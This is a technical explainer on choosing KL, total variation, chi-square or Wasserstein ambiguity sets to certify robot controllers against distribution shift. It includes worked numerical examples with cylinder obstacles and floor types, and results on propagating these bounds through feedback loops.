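# Choosing a divergence or a Wasserstein distance to define the distribution shifts a robot is certified against

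## What a guarantee over a set of distributions says

Many robots now depend on parts fitted to data, such as a neural network that turns camera images into steering commands, or a controller tuned over thousands of simulated runs. Engineers usually test such a robot on a sample of situations, but the results carry over to new situations only so far as those come from the same distribution. Often they do not, because a warehouse changes its shelving, the weather turns, or the simulator's friction was slightly wrong. Researchers call this distribution shift. Distributionally robust methods address it by requiring performance to hold for every probability distribution in a set.

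A guarantee over a set of distributions needs a rule for which distributions belong to the set. A common rule includes every distribution within a stated distance of the one that supplied the robot's training or test situations. Two families of distance are widely used. The f-divergences, of which the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the best known, compare the probabilities that two distributions assign to each outcome. Wasserstein distances measure how far outcomes would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Because the two families allow different shifts, a proof that covers a shift under one distance may not cover it under the other.

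### The parts of the statement

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, describe a robot by the equation $x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t); E)$, where $x$ is the robot's state, $u$ the command it receives and $E$ the environment. The environment includes anything external to the robot, such as a field of obstacles, gusts of wind or the object a gripper has to pick up. A policy $\pi$ turns sensor readings into commands. Together, the policy and the environment determine the whole run, which has a cost $C(\pi; E)$ between 0 and 1. If a run has cost 1 when the robot collides and 0 when it doesn't, the expected cost is the probability of a collision.

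Write $P$ for the nominal distribution, the one that produced the training or test environments. The ambiguity set contains every distribution $Q$ whose distance $d(Q,P)$ is at most $\rho$, the radius of the set. A certificate is a proved inequality

$$\sup_{Q:\; d(Q,P)\le \rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{E\sim Q}\,[\,C(\pi;E)\,]\;\le\; c .$$

The supremum on the left is the worst average cost that any distribution in the set can produce. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call the search for it "nature's subproblem".

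The inequality bounds an average over environments, so a bound of 0.1 on the failure probability still allows the robot to fail every time in one environment out of ten, without identifying which one. Engineers mostly know $P$ only through samples, so many certificates also carry a confidence level. A confidence of 99% refers to the randomness in collecting those samples, whereas $c$ refers to the environments the robot meets afterwards. The inequality is also guaranteed only if $Q$ lies in the set. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) assumes that the true distribution lies within a known radius of the nominal one, but finding such a radius is a separate problem.

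At radius zero, the set contains only $P$. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves such a certificate for a fixed policy on a new task from the same unknown distribution of tasks, and leaves a quantified shift to future work. At the other extreme, the set contains every distribution over the possible environments. The worst average outcome then equals the worst single outcome, as Kuhn and colleagues note, because a distribution may put all its probability on that outcome. If a robot fails in even one possible environment, the bound on its failure probability becomes 1, which is vacuous because it holds without any evidence.

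### Certifying a policy and training one

Robust training minimizes the same worst-case average, or something close to it, and may well produce a better robot without giving any guarantee about it. In *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, Ren and Majumdar (2021) train grasping policies on objects that a generative model makes harder for the current policy, such as mugs with smaller openings. These policies transferred better from simulation to a real robot arm than policies trained on randomly varied objects. But the method finds hard objects by following the gradient of the cost, which the simulator doesn't supply, so it uses a learned predictor of the cost instead. Ren and Majumdar's bound applies to this predicted cost. It is not known how far the true cost might exceed it, so the evidence for the method is experimental.

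Training can also produce a certificate. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, add worst-case perturbations of the data to each training step, and for smooth losses their analysis also bounds the loss over the population. They contrast this with the many heuristic defences available at the time. *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains* (2022) instead uses one algorithm to compute a model's worst-case loss and another to train models to reduce it. Keeping the two separate is helpful because one can also certify a badly trained policy, though the certified loss will be large.

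### Distances built on density ratios

Let $p$ and $q$ be the densities of $P$ and $Q$. An f-divergence starts from a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$:

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)\right].$$

In words, it is the average under $P$ of a penalty on how far the density ratio departs from 1. The choice $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the KL divergence of $Q$ relative to $P$,

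$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{Q}\!\left[\log\frac{q}{p}\right],$$

which is the average, over outcomes from $Q$, of the log of how many times more likely $Q$ makes them than $P$ does. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The order matters. Here the shifted distribution $Q$ always comes first, and exchanging the two defines a different ambiguity set.

Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event:

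$$\mathrm{TV}(Q,P)=\sup_{A}\,|Q(A)-P(A)| .$$

Total variation distance ranges from 0 to 1 and is the f-divergence with $f(t)=\tfrac12|t-1|$. The chi-square divergence uses $f(t)=(t-1)^2$, so it penalizes large density ratios more heavily.

For the KL or chi-square divergence to be finite, $Q$ must be absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, meaning that any event with probability zero under $P$ must also have probability zero under $Q$. Kuhn and colleagues trace this to the growth of $f$. When $f$ grows faster than linearly, any probability that $Q$ gives to outcomes outside the support of $P$ (the outcomes to which $P$ gives probability) makes the divergence infinite. The function that defines total variation grows only linearly, at rate ½, so total variation stays finite.

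### Distances built on moving probability

A Wasserstein distance needs two further ingredients. The ground cost $d(E,E')$ is the price of moving one unit of probability from environment $E'$ to environment $E$, for instance the difference between them in metres. A coupling $\gamma$ of $Q$ and $P$ is a joint distribution of two environments, the first of which follows $Q$ and the second $P$. Kuhn and colleagues picture the two distributions as piles of sand and the coupling as a plan for reshaping one pile into the other. With $\Gamma(Q,P)$ for the set of all such plans, the $p$-Wasserstein distance (this exponent $p$ has nothing to do with the density) is

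$$W_p(Q,P)=\inf_{\gamma\in\Gamma(Q,P)}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\big[d(E,E')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

For $p=1$, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Larger values of $p$ give more weight to long distances, and $W_\infty$ is the smallest achievable maximum distance. The result has the units of the ground cost, so an engineer can compare it with physical measurements. It doesn't use a density ratio, and the two distributions need not share any outcomes. According to the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the ground cost determines which perturbations the set includes, and the radius determines how conservative the resulting policy is.

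### Cylinders that grow

The obstacle-avoidance study by Majumdar and colleagues provides an example small enough to work by hand. A simulated ground robot with a radius of 0.27 m and a depth sensor drives among cylinders. All the cylinders in one environment share a single radius between 0.10 m and 1.10 m, and the training and test distributions differ only in how that radius varies across environments. Let $x$ be the radius in metres minus 0.10, so that $x$ runs from 0 to 1. In training, $x$ follows a Beta(0.8, 1.25) distribution, which favours thin cylinders, and at test it is uniform.

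The training density is $p(x)=x^{-0.2}(1-x)^{0.25}/1.0324$ and the test density is 1. Since $\log x$ and $\log(1-x)$ both integrate to $-1$ over the unit interval,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=-\int_0^1\log p(x)\,dx=\log 1.0324-0.2+0.25=0.0819\ \text{nats}.$$

The study reports this value, and its PAC-Bayes certificate (a high-confidence bound computed from sampled environments) holds for every test distribution within that divergence, including the uniform one. The other order, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, is almost the same, at 0.0816. Total variation is 0.153. The two distributions differ most in the probability of a radius below about 0.53 m, which is 58% in training and 43% at test.

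The 1-Wasserstein distance here uses the difference in radius as its ground distance. On a line, the optimal transport plan preserves order, so it matches the thinnest tenth of the training cylinders to the thinnest tenth of the test cylinders, and so on. Because the ratio $q/p$ increases with $x$, the test distribution stochastically dominates the training distribution, meaning that every quantile of the test radii is at least as large as the same quantile of the training radii. No cylinder is therefore matched to a thinner one, and the distance is the difference of the means, 0.60 m less 0.49 m, which is 0.11 m, or 41% of the robot's radius.

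Computing real collision rates requires a simulator, so for a calculation by hand we can assume that the robot fails exactly when the radius exceeds 1.0 m. This rule is an illustration and does not come from the study. Under it, the robot fails in 4.4% of training environments and 10% of test environments.

Making every test cylinder 5 mm thicker gives radii from 0.105 m to 1.105 m, and half a percent of the environments then contain cylinders thicker than the training distribution allows. The KL divergence rises from 0.0819 to infinity. It is also infinite with its arguments reversed, because the training distribution gives probability to radii below 0.105 m and the new test distribution gives none. No KL ball of finite radius around the training distribution therefore contains the new test distribution. By contrast, the Wasserstein distance grows by 5 mm, and the illustrative failure rate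 rises from 10% to 10.5%.

The KL divergence is infinite only because the training distribution ends abruptly at 1.10 m. If the radii of 1% of the training environments had been spread evenly between 1.10 m and 1.20 m, the divergence after the 5 mm change would be about 0.11 nats. A thin tail in the nominal distribution is enough to keep the divergence finite, but the designer has to include it in advance.

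Ren and Majumdar give a starker example, in which objects differ only in length and three distributions of that length are uniform on [0,1], [1,2] and [2,3] metres. Most people would say that the second distribution is closer to the first than the third is. But the KL divergence from the first is infinite for both, and the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, for both. The 1-Wasserstein distances from the first are 1 m and 2 m, respectively.

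| Nominal distribution and shifted distribution | KL (nats) | Total variation | 1-Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training radii, uniform test radii | 0.0819 | 0.153 | 0.110 m |
| Training radii, test radii 5 mm larger | infinite | 0.158 | 0.115 m |
| Lengths on [0,1], lengths on [1,2] | infinite | 1 | 1 m |
| Lengths on [0,1], lengths on [2,3] | infinite | 1 | 2 m |

### Shifting a distribution and perturbing an input

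Much of the literature on robust neural networks studies small changes to a single input that make the network err. A point-wise guarantee means that the prediction for a given input stays the same under any change up to a fixed size, whereas a distributional guarantee bounds average performance. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) describes both as games against an adversary. In the point-wise game, the adversary sees a data point and may move it anywhere within a ball, while in the distributional game it sees the training distribution and may replace it with any other in its neighbourhood. Bai and colleagues (2023) explain the practical difference in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*. A point-wise attack faces the same limit on every input, while a distributional attack can change some inputs more than others within an overall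 limit.

The cylinder example shows how much the worst-case failure rate increases when the shift can be uneven across environments. Under the training distribution and the illustrative failure rule, the failure rate is 4.4%. If each cylinder's radius can grow by at most 1 cm, only those with radii already above 0.99 m can cross the threshold, and the failure rate can rise to 5.0%. If the 1 cm limit instead applies to the average change over all environments, as in a 1-Wasserstein ball, the worst shift leaves most cylinders unchanged and moves the roughly 11% with radii between 0.83 m and 1.0 m just past the threshold, which raises the failure rate to about 16%.

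*Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) notes that ordinary point-wise adversarial training is a special case of Wasserstein robust optimization. A uniform limit on every move corresponds to the distance $W_\infty$, which *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* uses for its ambiguity set. The average move never exceeds the longest one, so a certificate for a 1-Wasserstein ball also covers the $W_\infty$ ball of the same radius. For these cylinders, certifying the larger 1-Wasserstein ball raises the failure bound from 5% to 16%.

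## Deciding which distribution the set surrounds

In the cylinder calculations, the ambiguity set surrounds the distribution of one physical quantity, the cylinder radius. An engineer could instead put it around the distribution of something the run produces, such as the robot's path or its smallest clearance from an obstacle. This choice determines how much data a given number of test runs supplies, what the set's radius means physically, and whether the set remains valid after someone changes the controller.

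### Where a shift can enter

| What may shift | Data from one run | Physical meaning of a shift | KL, total variation or Wasserstein? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment parameters, such as cylinder radius | One draw | The surroundings differ, for example thicker obstacles or a slipperier floor | All three, if the parameters are few |
| Initial state | One draw | The robot starts in different places or at different speeds | All three, if the state has few dimensions |
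| Disturbance at each step | One draw per step, if the steps are independent | Wind, friction or model error differs | Wasserstein from samples, the others after fitting a density |
| Whole trajectory | One draw with very many dimensions | Any of the above, or a new controller | Wasserstein, but only with enormous samples |
| One score, such as smallest clearance | One number | Runs go better or worse, for whatever reason | All three |

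A disturbance is whatever pushes the next state away from the model's prediction. Engineers usually estimate it by subtracting the predicted state from the recorded one rather than measuring it directly, so the estimate includes any error in the model.

Working from samples also restricts the choice of distance. A finite sample puts all its probability on individual points, so its KL divergence from any continuous distribution is infinite. A KL set therefore needs a fitted density or a histogram as its centre, whereas a Wasserstein set can be centred on the samples themselves. Micheli, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust System Level Synthesis*, chose the Wasserstein distance partly for this reason.

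Trajectories contain more information than single disturbances, but estimating their distribution takes far more data. Micheli and colleagues' radius for whole trajectories shrinks as $N^{-1/(nT)}$, where $N$ is the number of runs, $n$ the number of state dimensions and $T$ the number of steps. With two dimensions and ten steps, halving the radius takes about a million ($2^{20}$) times as many runs.

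Aolaritei, Lanzetti and Dörfler (2023), in *Capture, Propagate, and Control Distributional Uncertainty*, avoid most of this difficulty by sampling the disturbance at single steps, with the squared Euclidean distance as the ground cost. For two-dimensional disturbances, sixteen times as many samples halve the corresponding distance. If the true distribution at one step lies within a squared-cost radius $\varepsilon$ of the nominal one, the joint distribution over $t$ independent steps lies within $t\varepsilon$. The corresponding distance grows only with the square root of $t$, so 1 cm at one step becomes 10 cm for the combined disturbances of 100 steps.

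This saving depends on the steps being independent. A gust that lasts for a second pushes the robot the same way for many steps in a row, so the argument doesn't cover it. An engineer who expects such gusts has to collect whole disturbance sequences or model the gust as an environment parameter.

### Carrying a KL bound from one level to another

A bound on the environments is only useful if it says something about the runs. Let $g$ be any procedure that turns one random object into another, such as the simulator that turns an environment into a trajectory. Write $g(Q)$ for the distribution of its output when the input follows $Q$. For every f-divergence,

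$$D_f\big(g(Q)\,\|\,g(P)\big)\le D_f(Q\,\|\,P).$$

Passing two distributions through the same function cannot increase the $f$-divergence between them. This is the data-processing inequality. The probability of an output combines the probabilities of all the inputs that lead to it, so the output's density ratio is an average of the ratios of those inputs. Since $f$ is convex, its value at that average is at most the average of its values at the individual ratios.

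In the cylinder example, the uniform test radii are 0.0819 nats from the training radii. Recording only whether the robot fails under the illustrative rule reduces the divergence to 0.028 nats, between failure rates of 10% and 4.4%. The inequality holds in only one direction, so a small divergence between scores doesn't limit how far the environments have shifted.

The procedure $g$ can be random or discontinuous, as long as it is the same for both distributions. The inequality therefore holds even for a neural network that steers left around one cylinder and right around another that is a millimetre thicker.

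KL also has a simple rule for time. If the disturbances at different steps are independent under both distributions, their divergences add:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_1\otimes\dots\otimes Q_T\,\|\,P_1\otimes\dots\otimes P_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\,\|\,P_t).$$

A shift of 0.001 nats a step adds up to 0.1 nats over 100 steps. If the disturbance is Gaussian with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 22 cm, moving its mean by $m$ shifts the distribution by $m^2/(2\sigma^2)$ nats, so a constant extra push of 1 cm a step produces a shift of about 0.001 nats a step. By the data-processing inequality, the resulting trajectory distributions differ by at most 0.1 nats, whatever the controller does.

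### Carrying a Wasserstein bound through a feedback loop

A Wasserstein distance can grow when it passes through a map. If $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, then

$$W_p\big(g(Q),g(P)\big)\le L\,W_p(Q,P),$$

because any plan for moving the inputs is also a plan for moving the outputs, and each move becomes at most $L$ times as long.

Suppose that the robot's state follows $x'=f(x)+w$, where $f$ includes the controller and the disturbance $w$ is independent of the current state. Let $\delta$ be the 1-Wasserstein distance between the shifted and nominal disturbances, and $D_t$ the distance between the shifted and nominal states at step $t$. The map stretches the existing difference by at most $L$, and the new disturbance adds at most $\delta$. If both robots start from the same distribution, this gives

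$$D_{t+1}\le L D_t+\delta,\qquad D_t\le \delta\,(1+L+\dots+L^{t-1}).$$

With the same 1 cm shift in the disturbance, if the closed loop contracts differences by a factor of 0.9 at each step, the sum never exceeds $0.01/(1-0.9)$, so the distribution of the state always stays within 0.10 m of the nominal one. If the loop neither contracts nor expands differences, the bound is 1 m after 100 steps. If it expands them by a factor of 1.05 at each step, the bound is about 26 m after 100 steps.

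The KL bound on the trajectories is 0.1 nats in all three cases, and even the divergence between the final states differs little. For a linear loop with the Gaussian disturbance above, the final-state divergence after 100 steps is about 0.02 nats when the loop contracts by 0.9 and 0.04 nats when it expands by 1.05. The expanding loop magnifies the ordinary disturbances along with the shift. After 100 steps, the state has a standard deviation of about 90 m, so a displacement of 26 m hardly changes the density ratio.

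Better feedback therefore shrinks a Wasserstein set for the state but not the KL radius of the trajectories. A KL certificate still benefits from stable feedback, but only because the robot performs better under the nominal distribution. The Wasserstein rule, however, needs a finite Lipschitz constant. The network that switches sides at a particular cylinder radius doesn't have one, so a bound on the radii gives no useful bound on the paths.

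The 0.10 m limit also applies to each moment separately, but a collision can happen at any moment in the run. Suppose the nominal robot has no disturbance, and the shifted robot has a 1% chance at each step of a 1 m push, always in the same direction. This is also a 1 cm shift in the disturbance, measured by $W_1$. In a linear loop that multiplies the deviation by 0.9 at each step, the average deviation stays below 0.10 m, yet 63% of 100-step runs contain a deviation of at least 1 m. To certify a whole run, an engineer has to bound the trajectories or limit each push with $W_\infty$.

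### Propagating the whole set

A Lipschitz constant describes the greatest stretching in any direction, but a robot's dynamics may stretch some directions and compress others. Aolaritei, Lanzetti and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Distributional Uncertainty Propagation via Optimal Transport* of a linear map that multiplies one coordinate by $n$ and sets all the others to zero. The other coordinates then have no uncertainty, but a ball with $n$ times the original radius still allows large deviations in all of them.

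Their remedy is to keep the radius and change the ground cost. For an invertible map $f$, the image of the ball around $P$ with ground cost $c$ is exactly the ball of the same radius around $f(P)$ with the cost

$$c'(y,y')=c\big(f^{-1}(y),f^{-1}(y')\big).$$

Moving probability between two outputs has the same transport cost as moving it between the inputs that produced them. This also holds for nonlinear maps, although the new transport cost may be awkward to compute.

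The result can be exact even if a linear map isn't invertible. If the matrix $A$ has full row rank, meaning it can produce every output, its pseudoinverse replaces $f^{-1}$ in the formula. The ground cost must depend only on the difference between two points, and adding a perpendicular component to that difference must not lower the cost. Any increasing function of Euclidean distance meets both conditions. If $A$ can't produce every output, the new ball is only an upper bound, because it also contains distributions over outcomes the system can't reach.

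Aolaritei and colleagues prove upper bounds for non-invertible nonlinear maps, under conditions on the ground cost. One example is the map from a position to its distance from a fixed point. With ordinary distance as the ground cost, a set of radius 10 cm for a robot's position gives a set of radius 10 cm for its distance from a post.

Independent noise also turns an exact result into a bound. If the noise always moves the state by $-0.1$ or $+0.1$, the state must have some spread afterwards, but the ball used as a bound contains a distribution with no spread. This looseness is usually harmless for safety because it only adds distributions to the set.

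Aolaritei and colleagues tested how much control effort the more precise propagation saves. They steered a two-dimensional linear system into a square target in ten steps, using only five recorded noise trajectories. A plan with radius zero worked on those five but often missed the target with new noise. With squared-cost radii of 0.1 and 0.3, the plans reached the target under new noise and used 8.5% and 14.9% more control effort, measured by the sum of squared commands. The Lipschitz bound raised the effort by 29.3%. These results come from one small system, but they suggest that loose propagation can cause much of the extra effort that robustness appears to require.

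In the 2023 paper by Aolaritei and colleagues, the two parts of the linear controller $u=Kx+v$ affect the set differently. The planned input $v$ moves its centre, and the feedback gain $K$ changes its size and shape through the closed-loop matrix $A+BK$. Planning a different path can therefore move the set away from an obstacle, but shrinking the set requires changing $K$.

### When the controller moves the distribution

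A new controller takes the robot to different places, so it changes the distribution of trajectories and scores even if the world stays the same. A set built around old runs then has the wrong centre. Cylinder radii don't depend on how the robot steers, so a set built around their distribution doesn't need to move when the controller changes. This is a strong reason to build the set around external quantities where possible. But some quantities that seem external can still depend on the controller. A pedestrian may step back from a fast car, and calculated disturbances may contain model error that varies with the robot's state and commands.

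*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which changing the controller makes a safe system unsafe. A state $x$ has to stay above zero. In the model, the command $u$ changes $x$ at the rate $u$, but the true rate is $-(1+x)u$, so the model has the wrong sign. The first controller always commands $-0.3$, which in reality raises $x$, and every run is safe. In 90% of these runs, the model error never exceeds about 1.34.

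An engineer might then build a second controller that keeps the state safe for any model error up to 1.34. It commands at least $+0.84$ throughout the safe runs' starting range because the model predicts that this will raise $x$, but $x$ falls and every run leaves the safe region. A larger margin would make the controller push harder in the wrong direction. The margin was valid for the runs used to calculate it, but the new controller's model errors all exceed 1.34.

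#### Letting the set depend on the controller

Micheli and colleagues address this problem for linear systems whose model has a known maximum error. They use system level synthesis, a method of designing a controller by choosing the closed-loop response $\Phi$, the matrix that turns the disturbances of a run into its states and commands. From each recorded run $y^i$, they calculate the disturbances $\hat w^i$ that the model implies. The product $\Phi\hat w^i$ is then the model's prediction of how the new controller would have behaved under those disturbances. A Wasserstein set surrounds these predictions, so its centre moves with the controller. Its radius depends on the controller too:

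$$\rho(\Phi)=\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\Phi\hat w^i-y^i\big\|+\frac{s}{1-\theta}\,G(\Phi).$$

Here $G(\Phi)$ measures how strongly disturbances affect later states and commands, and $s$ bounds the distance between the sampled and true disturbances. $\theta$ must be less than 1 and greater than the product of $G(\Phi)$ and the maximum model error.

The first term accounts for model error. If the engineer keeps the old controller, this term is zero even when the model is wrong, because the calculated disturbances include the model's errors and the predictions therefore reproduce the recorded runs. For a new controller with $\theta=0.1$, the term is 11% of the average distance between the predicted runs and the recorded ones. The second term accounts for limited data about the disturbances and remains even if the model is perfect.

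The difficulty is $s$, which follows the very slow rate for whole trajectories. Micheli and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation in practice. This may well give a good controller, but the confidence level in their theorem applies only if the chosen value is also large enough to satisfy the theorem.

#### Updating the controller in small steps

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) defines the shift on the distribution of a single score per run. For a car near a pedestrian, the score is the largest distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions. The car drives the same plan many times, and conformal prediction, which turns calibration scores into a bound with a stated confidence, gives a margin $q$ that covers 90% of the scores.

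Before changing the plan, the method bounds how far the pedestrian could move in response if her intentions stayed the same. Under Lipschitz assumptions about the car and the pedestrian, this bound is $\beta$ times the largest change in any command. No run's score can rise by more than this amount, so it also bounds the $W_\infty$ distance between the old and new scores. Adding it to $q$ gives a valid margin for the new plan.

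This leaves a circular problem, since the new plan depends on the margin and the margin on the new plan. One solution assumes that the plan changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in margin. Let $\kappa$ be that multiple times $\beta$. If $\kappa$ is below 1 and $q$ is no larger than the current margin $r$, the smallest margin that satisfies the bound is

$$r_{\text{new}}=\frac{q+\kappa r}{1+\kappa}.$$

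In a quadcopter experiment with $\kappa=0.6$, the initial margin was 8 m and the first runs gave $q=1.31$ m. The next margin was therefore 3.82 m, and after several rounds it settled near 1 m. The proof that the margins converge requires $\kappa$ below 1/3, so it doesn't apply to this experiment.

The simulation of a car and a pedestrian gives the clearest evidence for the allowance. With it, the margin settled near 0.78 m and covered the pedestrian's motion at the 90% target. Without it, recalibrating after each policy change let coverage fall almost to zero in the early rounds before it recovered. Calibrating only once gave a margin of about 0.54 m, and coverage collapsed. In the quadcopter experiment, all the methods avoided every collision. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves and reacted little to the policy changes.

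The main weakness is that $\beta$ can be large. For the pedestrian model, the general formula gives a value of roughly 190 when separations are restricted to at least 0.8 m. Changing a velocity command by 1 cm/s would then add 1.9 m to the margin, more than twice the margin's final size. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also allow $\beta$ to be estimated from data, which can give a much smaller value, but the guarantee then depends on that estimate being large enough.

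The 2026 study extends the method to feedback controllers and uses the largest model error in a run as the score. All the randomness comes from the initial state, and $\beta$ grows exponentially with the length of the run. In a simulated maze of 17 round obstacles, the margin with the allowance covered the model error in 99.8% of runs, against a target of 90%. Recalibrating without an allowance covered 87.2%, and calibrating once covered 66.8%. All three controllers stayed safe in every run, so the results support the coverage claim but don't show that the allowance prevents collisions.

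## Using KL and other f-divergences

A KL ambiguity set around the training distribution of cylinders contains only distributions over the same cylinders in different proportions. Thick cylinders can become more common and thin ones rarer, but a thickness that never occurs in training has probability zero throughout the set. This restriction makes the worst case easy to calculate, but KL certificates suit changes in how often each thickness occurs much better than the appearance of new thicknesses.

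### What the set contains

Let $c(E)$ be the cost of a run in environment $E$, and $B$ the radius in nats. Every distribution $Q$ in the set has a density ratio $w(E)=q(E)/p(E)$, which acts as a weight on the training environments. A weight of 2 makes an environment twice as common. In terms of these weights,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\mathbb{E}_P[w\,c],\qquad \mathbb{E}_P[w]=1,\qquad \mathbb{E}_P[w\log w]\le B .$$

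Any non-negative weights that satisfy the last two conditions give a distribution in the set, so the engineer doesn't have to guess what form the shift will take. For the uniform test radii, the weight is 0.67 at a cylinder radius of 0.20 m and 1.8 at 1.00 m.

The radius $B$ also limits how common an event can become. If an event has probability $p$ under $P$, the nearest distribution that makes it certain is $\log(1/p)$ nats away. Under the illustrative rule that the robot fails when the cylinder radius exceeds 1.0 m, it fails in 4.4% of training environments, so a distribution in which it always fails is 3.1 nats away. A KL certificate with a larger radius is vacuous because it has to cover that distribution.

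### Finding the worst reweighting

The worst distribution puts extra weight on costly environments, but putting all the weight on the costliest ones would usually exceed the radius. The best compromise weights each environment by the exponential of its cost. For any number $t>0$, let $P_t$ be the distribution with

$$\frac{p_t(E)}{p(E)}=\frac{e^{c(E)/t}}{Z_t},\qquad Z_t=\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{c/t}\big].$$

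A KL divergence is never negative, and writing out the divergence of $Q$ from $P_t$ gives

$$0\le \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_t)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)-\tfrac1t\,\mathbb{E}_Q[c]+\log Z_t .$$

Rearranging this shows that $\mathbb{E}_Q[c]$ is at most $t\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+t\log Z_t$, and therefore at most $tB+t\log Z_t$ for every $Q$ in the set. This holds for every $t$, so the smallest value is also a valid bound, and it turns out to be exact:

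$$\sup_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le B}\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\inf_{t>0}\Big\{tB+t\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{c/t}\big]\Big\}.$$

The right-hand side is the dual of the worst-case problem and replaces a search over all distributions with a search over one number. Lowering $t$ concentrates $P_t$ on the high-cost environments and moves it further from $P$. If some $t$ puts $P_t$ $B$ nats from $P$, then $P_t$ is the worst distribution. If the set is so large that no $t$ does this, the bound equals the highest cost that occurs under $P$. *Robust Stochastic Outperformance under Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity* (2025) solves the same kind of problem by finding the one multiplier value at which the divergence equals the radius.

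Other f-divergences have a similar dual with a second number, $\eta$, to search over:

$$\inf_{t>0,\;\eta}\Big\{\eta+tB+t\,\mathbb{E}_P\Big[f^*\Big(\frac{c-\eta}{t}\Big)\Big]\Big\},\qquad f^*(y)=\sup_x\,[xy-f(x)].$$

*Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026), a paper about decisions under costly information, proves a dual of this kind even for divergences whose $f$ isn't smooth. For the chi-square divergence, an environment's worst-case weight rises linearly with its cost instead of exponentially, and is zero if the cost is low enough.

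In an invented example, a delivery robot meets dry, wet and oily floors, which have no natural distance between them, and only their frequencies change. Solving for the reweighting with $B=0.0819$ gives $t\approx0.29$.

| Floor | Share in testing | Failure rate on this floor | Share in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 1% | 82% |
| Wet | 9% | 10% | 11% |
| Oily | 1% | 60% | 7% |

The overall failure rate rises from 2.4% to 6.1%, mostly because oily floors become seven times as common. If the engineer knew only the overall rate of 2.4%, the same radius would give a bound of 10.8%. The bound is lower when the engineer also knows that the shift changes only how often each type of floor occurs, because the robot still fails on just 1% of dry floors.

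### From a failure rate to a bound

If every run has cost 0 or 1, the exponential weights take only two values, one for all failures and one for all successes. The worst case then depends on $P$ only through the failure probability $p$. Write

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p)=q\log\frac qp+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

for the KL divergence between two failure probabilities. The exact worst case is the largest $q$ for which $\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p)\le B$. By the data-processing inequality, no distribution in the set can fail more often than this, and the exponential weights reach it.

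For the cylinders, $p=4.4\%$ and $B=0.0819$, which gives a worst-case failure rate of 14.9%. The worst distribution makes each failing environment 3.4 times as common and multiplies the frequency of the others by 0.89. The uniform test distribution has the same divergence from $P$ but a failure rate of only 10%, because part of its divergence comes from changes in the frequencies of radii that the robot handles safely.

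Researchers often use simpler bounds that avoid solving for $q$:

| Method | Formula | Bound for the cylinders |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binary KL inversion | largest $q$ with $\mathrm{kl}(q\,\Vert\,p)\le B$ | 14.9% |
| Donsker-Varadhan inequality, $t=1$ | $B+\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^c]$ | 15.5% |
| General f-divergence inequality applied to KL | $B+\mathbb{E}_P[e^c]-1$ | 15.8% |
| Pinsker's inequality | $p+\sqrt{B/2}$ | 24.6% |

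The Donsker-Varadhan inequality is the dual with $t$ fixed at 1 instead of optimized, which loosens the bound only slightly here because the best value of $t$ is 0.75. It also gives a bound for every radius at once, since the failure rate under any $Q$ is at most 7.3% plus the KL divergence of $Q$ from $P$. *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model* (Yan, Zhou and Guo, 2024) builds a training method on bounds of this form. The engineer chooses an acceptable loss under $P$ instead of a radius, and the method searches for the model whose loss grows most slowly with the divergence. This is useful when nobody can justify a particular radius.

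Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by $\sqrt{B/2}$, so it adds about 20 percentage points to any original failure rate. At a rate of 50% this is almost exact, since the bound is 70.2% and the true worst case is 70.0%. Robots worth certifying usually fail far less often, and for them the exact inversion gives a much tighter bound and takes only a few lines of code.

### How the divergences treat rare failures

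The choice of f-divergence matters most when failures are rare. To compare the divergences fairly, suppose each set is just large enough to contain the uniform test distribution. The radii are then 0.0819 nats for KL, 0.185 for chi-square and 0.153 for total variation. The exact worst case is $p+\sqrt{B\,p(1-p)}$ for chi-square and $p+B$ for total variation, where $B$ is now the radius of the corresponding set.

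| Failure rate under $P$ | Worst case, KL | Worst case, chi-square | Worst case, total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | 14.9% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 0.1% | 3.2% | 1.5% | 15.4% |
| One in a million | 1.0% | 0.04% | 15.3% |
| Zero | Zero | Zero | 15.3% |

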